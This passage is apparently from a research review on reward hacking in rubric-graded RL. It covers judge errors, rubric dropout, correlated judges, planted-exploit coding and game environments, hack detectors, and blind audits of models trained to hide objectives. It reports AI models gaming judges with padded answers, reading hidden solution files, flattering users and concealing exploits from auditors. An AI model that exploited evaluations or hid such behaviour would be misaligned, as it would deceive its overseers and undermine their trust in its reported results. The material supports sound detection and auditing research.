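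The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the quirks of one model. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 described every error, so some of the similarity may come from how it describes errors.

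A policy can benefit from these mistakes without doing anything strange. For example, all three can raise the score of an answer that mentions every relevant topic without committing to details, and that answer would look reasonable to anyone who read it quickly.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. It compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in view:

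1. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions.
2. The developer computes the average log-probability that the policy gives each token of those answers, once with the rubric present and once without it.
3. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it.

Suppose the policy typically gives a token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is $\log(0.45/0.60) \approx -0.29$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

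The gap's correlation with the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 across the four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, while the proxy reward kept rising to the end. The gap is therefore a useful signal for when to stop training.

The practical gain was small here. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing by proxy reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. High correlations are also easier to get when both curves rise and then flatten, and the team trained each configuration only once.

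The gap depends on how well the policy answers when given the rubric. In these experiments it answered well. Even the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric, compared with 0.25 without it. But the gap is measured against answers written to the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric has the wrong criteria.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answers

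A policy can satisfy a rubric honestly and still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model with the final medical model from the strong-judge run. When the three judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without rubrics:

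| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Criteria that require a fact, disclaimer or style feature accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content accounted for only 8.6%, probably because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

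Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points to the total score. The share of error-checking criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Had that share fallen to zero, the total would have dropped by only $0.086 \times 51.6 \approx 4.4$ points, about a third of what the policy gained by adding material.

Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was about the same. The policy apparently made more false claims mostly because it made more claims overall.

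The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. The judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes what the rubrics encouraged. No people compared the answers, so it is unclear how many readers would share the judges' preference.

The strong-judge policy scored clearly higher on HealthBench than the starting model, but when the panel rated answers to HealthBench questions without rubrics, it rated the policy's answers 0.24 points lower overall. An outside benchmark can share the reward's faults if it is built the same way. HealthBench is independent of the training rubrics, but it also grades with rubrics, and 76% of its weight rewards the presence of something.

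Some gaps in a rubric are easy to find before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model searches for bad answers that satisfy the whole rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. The method works only for faults that the searching model can produce and a quality judge can recognize.

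### Why a constant bias can't make the curves diverge

A reference judge may simply be stricter than the training judge, so a gap between their scores doesn't by itself show reward hacking. A separate team, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore looked at how the scores changed. Let $q_t$ be the average true quality at step $t$, and suppose each judge adds a constant error:

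$$\text{proxy}_t = q_t + b_P, \qquad \text{reference}_t = q_t + b_R.$$

If each judge's average error stays constant, both judges' scores change by the same amount between any two checkpoints. So if one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's average error must have changed.

"Constant" here describes the judge's average error, which can change even when how the judge scores does not. For example, if a judge always gives extra credit for lists, its average error grows as the policy writes more lists.

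The two judges' scores diverged during training. The team trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the policy's answers to a hard subset of HealthBench. Claude's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

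We can conclude from this argument that a judge's error changed, but we can't tell which judge's. If the reference judge penalizes long answers and the policy starts writing longer ones, the scores it gives could fall even if quality doesn't. The team acknowledges this possibility and gives other evidence against it. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

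Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organized", raises the reward only when that criterion is in use.

Dropout doesn't change which answers training favors on average, apart from an overall scale that GRPO removes. It adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage rests on a few criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the variance of the lead is

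$$0.25 \times 1^2 = 0.25 \quad\text{for one criterion,} \qquad 0.25 \times 10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.025 \quad\text{for ten.}$$

The broadly better answer gets a steadier signal. The team offers this as an intuition and not as a proven explanation. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Training | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited only by the training judge | Reward on training rubrics |
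|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

The training reward is almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who watched only that number would have no reason to use dropout. Dropout slows the decline in the reference score but doesn't stop it. On science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout, but finding that peak requires a reference judge or a substitute.

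### Do the reference judges deserve more trust?

The obvious objection is that reference judges make mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one:

| Judge | Medical | Science |
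|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's agreement with experts is within the range other studies report between human graders, but hardly better than that of the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel rejects a criterion that this judge accepts, either could be wrong, since they are about equally reliable. Some of the 15 to 28% exploitation in those runs may therefore be the panel's own error. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because the panel is more accurate than that judge and the gap between them widened during training. But the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the panel is on answers that a policy has optimized.

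Agreement among several judges adds less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known labels. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

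$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Choosing judges from different providers did not help much. On the same test, frontier models from different providers shared errors about as often as models from one provider. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent but made its majority vote slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone.

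*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem when it compared judges with human labels. Nine models from seven families decided how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Together, they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A unanimous verdict was good evidence but far from proof, since it matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

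Shared errors matter most when a policy learns to exploit them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the training score rose to its maximum while the reference score fell, which is the usual pattern. When they had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, both scores rose.

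The second kind of judge appeared to solve the problem by the usual test, even though a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to write answers that didn't do what the user asked and instead contained text designed to persuade a judge that they were excellent. The reference judge kept accepting these answers even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against this. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, where the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

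The training judge probably inherited the reference judge's blind spot along with its reasoning. Policies trained with judges that had learned from the reference judge's scores alone did not fool the reference judge. A developer should therefore avoid using the same model to teach the training judge and to check the results. A small gap between the two judges' scores is much weaker evidence of safety than a growing gap is of hacking. Human ratings of the same answers can reveal errors that the two judges share, although human raters also produce false positives.

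The one clue in the reference score was a sudden jump after 700 to 1,000 steps of slow growth, which suggests that the policy had found a strategy that worked. Liu and colleagues identified the strategy by reading roughly 100 answers, all of which used it.

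## Testing the detectors on known exploits

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows how many exploits exist or how many a measure such as the exploitation rate has missed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting exploits themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with CHERRL's biases, or by measuring a judge's errors before training starts.

### Exploits that a program can log

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Each game runs inside a simulated file system that contains one or more exploits: a file with the solution, source code with a usable bug, a file with the opponent's instructions, or a file whose text is shown directly to the opponent. A program given the locations of the exploits checks every action and flags any that uses one, so no judge has to interpret the transcript.

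Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of three-game sessions contained at least one exploit. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate (8.5%) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest (28.5%). In games without an exploit, the two models won about equally often (52.3% and 50.7%), so comparing their skill at the games would not have revealed the difference in their exploit rates.

In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the method to 89 realistic programming tasks. They added a folder called "admin" containing each task's reference solution and tests, and used the operating system's file watchers to log any access. They ran five models that were current at the time, with no warning or with one of four increasingly specific ones. These are the percentages of runs that triggered a flag:

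| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

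The column headings paraphrase the warnings. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a specific exploit could remove it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure comes from about 88 runs and has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the small differences between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean little.

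The log records only the planted exploits, so an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, which is why Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But the log also doesn't distinguish cheating from curiosity. The researchers describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should stay out, although its published text only explains what the folder contains. One run without a warning counts as a hack even though Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

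The study cost about $2,500 in model calls. The flagged transcripts are public, so a developer could also use them to measure how many known exploits an LLM monitor catches. They would not help with flattery, because it doesn't involve a file that a detector could monitor.

### Flawed answers and pooled transcripts

An overseer can also be tested on pairs of answers in which one has a known flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 such pairs. For 784 of them, two attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping the length almost the same. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an older general-purpose benchmark.

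Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages hide much larger failures. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 74.2% overall but only 21.4% on pairs where the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats. A policy trained against it would probably learn to sound more certain than it should.

RewardHackBench classes the removal of caveats as sycophancy, together with two other ways of going along too readily with the user. The same reward model scored 98.6% on one of those, so even a separate sycophancy average would have hidden the problem. All the sycophancy pairs concern law, policy or compliance. The general-purpose pairs cover off-topic answers and style that masks errors, so the benchmark doesn't test flattery about a poem or a personal decision.

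In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) test detectors that look for reward hacking in a policy's output. They combined eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows, each labelled as hacking or clean. In their main experiment, six inexpensive language models read about 5,000 free-form transcripts and estimated the probability that each contained reward hacking.

Each detector has an AUROC score, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean transcript. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best, at 0.962. It was right 93% of the time and raised false alarms on 3.5% of clean transcripts. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.817 and raised false alarms on 35% of clean transcripts.

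Even the better false alarm rate could be too high in practice, because exploits may be much rarer in a real training run than in a benchmark. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are hacks, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. It flags 90 real hacks and about 347 clean answers, so about one flag in five is correct. A developer could still use the detector to choose which answers to read, but would have to correct for its errors to estimate how common hacking is.

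The main experiment's scores don't apply to sycophancy, because RH-Detect includes it only among its 66,760 multiple-choice rows, which that experiment left out. Quan and colleagues did test one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the multiple-choice material. It scored 0.587, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.783 on free-form transcripts.

The detectors were also weaker on two datasets of long sessions in which agents use tools. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 points less accurate on these two datasets than on the others. The two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

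### Blind audits

A developer investigating a new model doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues recreated this situation at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began exploiting the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

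Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything concerning:

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | Found the cause | 31 hours |
| 3 | Training data, and conversation with the model | Found the cause | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 hours |

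The first two teams used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to text about reward model biases and led both teams to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let it continue, a technique called *prefilling*. The continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's exploitative behaviors.

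Access to the training data made the biggest difference, since all three successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining text provided. Marks and colleagues later showed that ordinary semantic search could have found the documents that team 1 found with its autoencoder. The comparison between teams 1 and 2 is also less informative than it looks, because they were a single team until one member solved the puzzle in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake.

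This audit was unusually easy for anyone who could search the training data, because that data included written descriptions of the reward model's biases, which wouldn't be there for real biases. On the other hand, the model had been trained specifically to resist questioning, unlike most policies.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model harder to keep its secret. Two conversational techniques almost never revealed information about the biases in the new model, though they had done so in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original. An autoencoder feature still activated when the model exploited a bias, but it also activated on chemistry and other technical text. No blind team tried to use it, so nobody knows whether it would have led auditors to the answer.

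With only one model and four teams, it is hard to tell a good technique from a lucky guess. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right:

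| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

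The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model they added nothing, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, unlike in the 2025 audit, perhaps because this agent had no training data to search with them.

The average also hides a difference in detecting sycophancy. The Petri transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall, but with them it identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. Deference may take several turns to appear, and Petri produces long conversations. A developer choosing tools by their overall success rate would have discarded the one that was better at detecting this failure.

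How the models had learned their behavior mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions and had weaker secrecy training. The agent succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and had stronger secrecy training. On this second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

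Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The success rates therefore don't measure how often such an agent would flag a harmless model.

### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A judge usually has many flaws, and a policy may exploit only a few. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges graded answers to math problems by comparing them with a reference answer. Some judges accepted strings that contain no answer, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:".

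A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces the string and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two into a string's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the string, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for it. Suppose a policy writes string A in 2% of its answers and string B in 0.5%, and the judge accepts A 61% of the time and B 90% of the time. The exposures are

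$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 256 \times 0.005 \times 0.90 \approx 1.2,$$

so the policy should exploit A first, even though the judge is more easily fooled by B.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely wrote these strings by itself, with only 19 of about 175,000 answers matching any of the team's 14 patterns. So Lyu and colleagues added the strings to its fine-tuning examples in different amounts, then ran GRPO against seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest starting frequency in only two.

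They also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four of these, they blocked one string, as a developer might after discovering it, and exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three. In the other six, they planted only two strings, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the correct exploit in all six, and roughly when it would take hold.

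A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers and the other was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted the empty strings more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, each accepted answer has an advantage of

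$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are typical early rates for the hard and easy problems. When honest attempts usually fail, a trick that works stands out more, so training reinforces it more strongly.

Exposure predicts only which exploit takes over first. In four runs, the first string to take over had the lower false positive rate, and in three of those the other string had replaced it by step 300. The method also requires a list of candidate flaws and an answer key for measuring how often the judge accepts them. For sycophancy, the starting frequency would be easy to estimate because many models already agree with mistaken users quite often, but measuring the judge's error rate would require trusted verdicts on the advice.

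*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) offers a way to find flaws that nobody has already identified. A second model repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions to raise the reward, and the policy itself isn't trained. If the highest-reward instructions exploit the reward, they often describe how. One test setting rewards agreement with delusional ideas, but only from users who trust AI uncritically. There, the optimized instructions explained the strategy clearly, while policies trained with reinforcement learning rarely mentioned in their reasoning why they treated the two groups of users differently.

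The search also needed 20 to 160 times fewer answers from the policy than reinforcement learning did. But in most of the searches, the team explicitly asked the second model to look for exploits. The team also chose exploits that a policy can carry out without reasoning, which are the ones written reasoning is least likely to reveal.

A detector that reads a model's written reasoning can stop working if training also acts on that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run of this kind. In that run, hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

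### From planted exploits to natural ones

Some findings from planted exploits carry over to exploits that arise in training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, only the policy's habits were artificial, while the judges' errors were natural. The two related judges differed in the same direction as in earlier training runs by Huang and colleagues, where a policy had exploited the more accurate judge and not the other. An exposure threshold set on the first four judges also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three judges that the team had set aside for testing.

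There is similar evidence for reward models. Liu, Bo and colleagues used the legal pairs to find directions in each model's internal activity associated with the flaws, then removed them from the score calculation. This improved seven of the eight models' results on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, math and safety. Anthropic has also used methods from its auditing game in audits of production models, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues.

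Other results show that success on one exploit may not carry over to others. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass is to cheat, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, which suggests that the exploits are not interchangeable.

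Detectors can also be specific to the kind of data they were trained on. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacking on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been held out. Its AUROC improved on five of the held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. Training on the multiple-choice sycophancy rows raised its AUROC on similar questions to 0.999, but its AUROC on free-form transcripts was 0.492, no better than guessing.

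The planted behaviors may be too easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, recognizable part of its internal activity, while a natural exploit may grow out of many small influences. Planted behaviors involving files, fixed strings or chocolate in recipes are also unusually distinct, unlike flattery, which can increase a little in every answer.

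Missing a planted exploit is therefore stronger evidence about a detector than catching one. A detector that misses an obvious exploit will probably miss subtler ones of the same kind, but one that catches it may have learned only to recognize that particular exploit. Of these tests, the one with trusting and skeptical users is closest to real sycophancy, because the policy learns to flatter from its reward. Even there, the researchers decided in advance which users would reward flattery.
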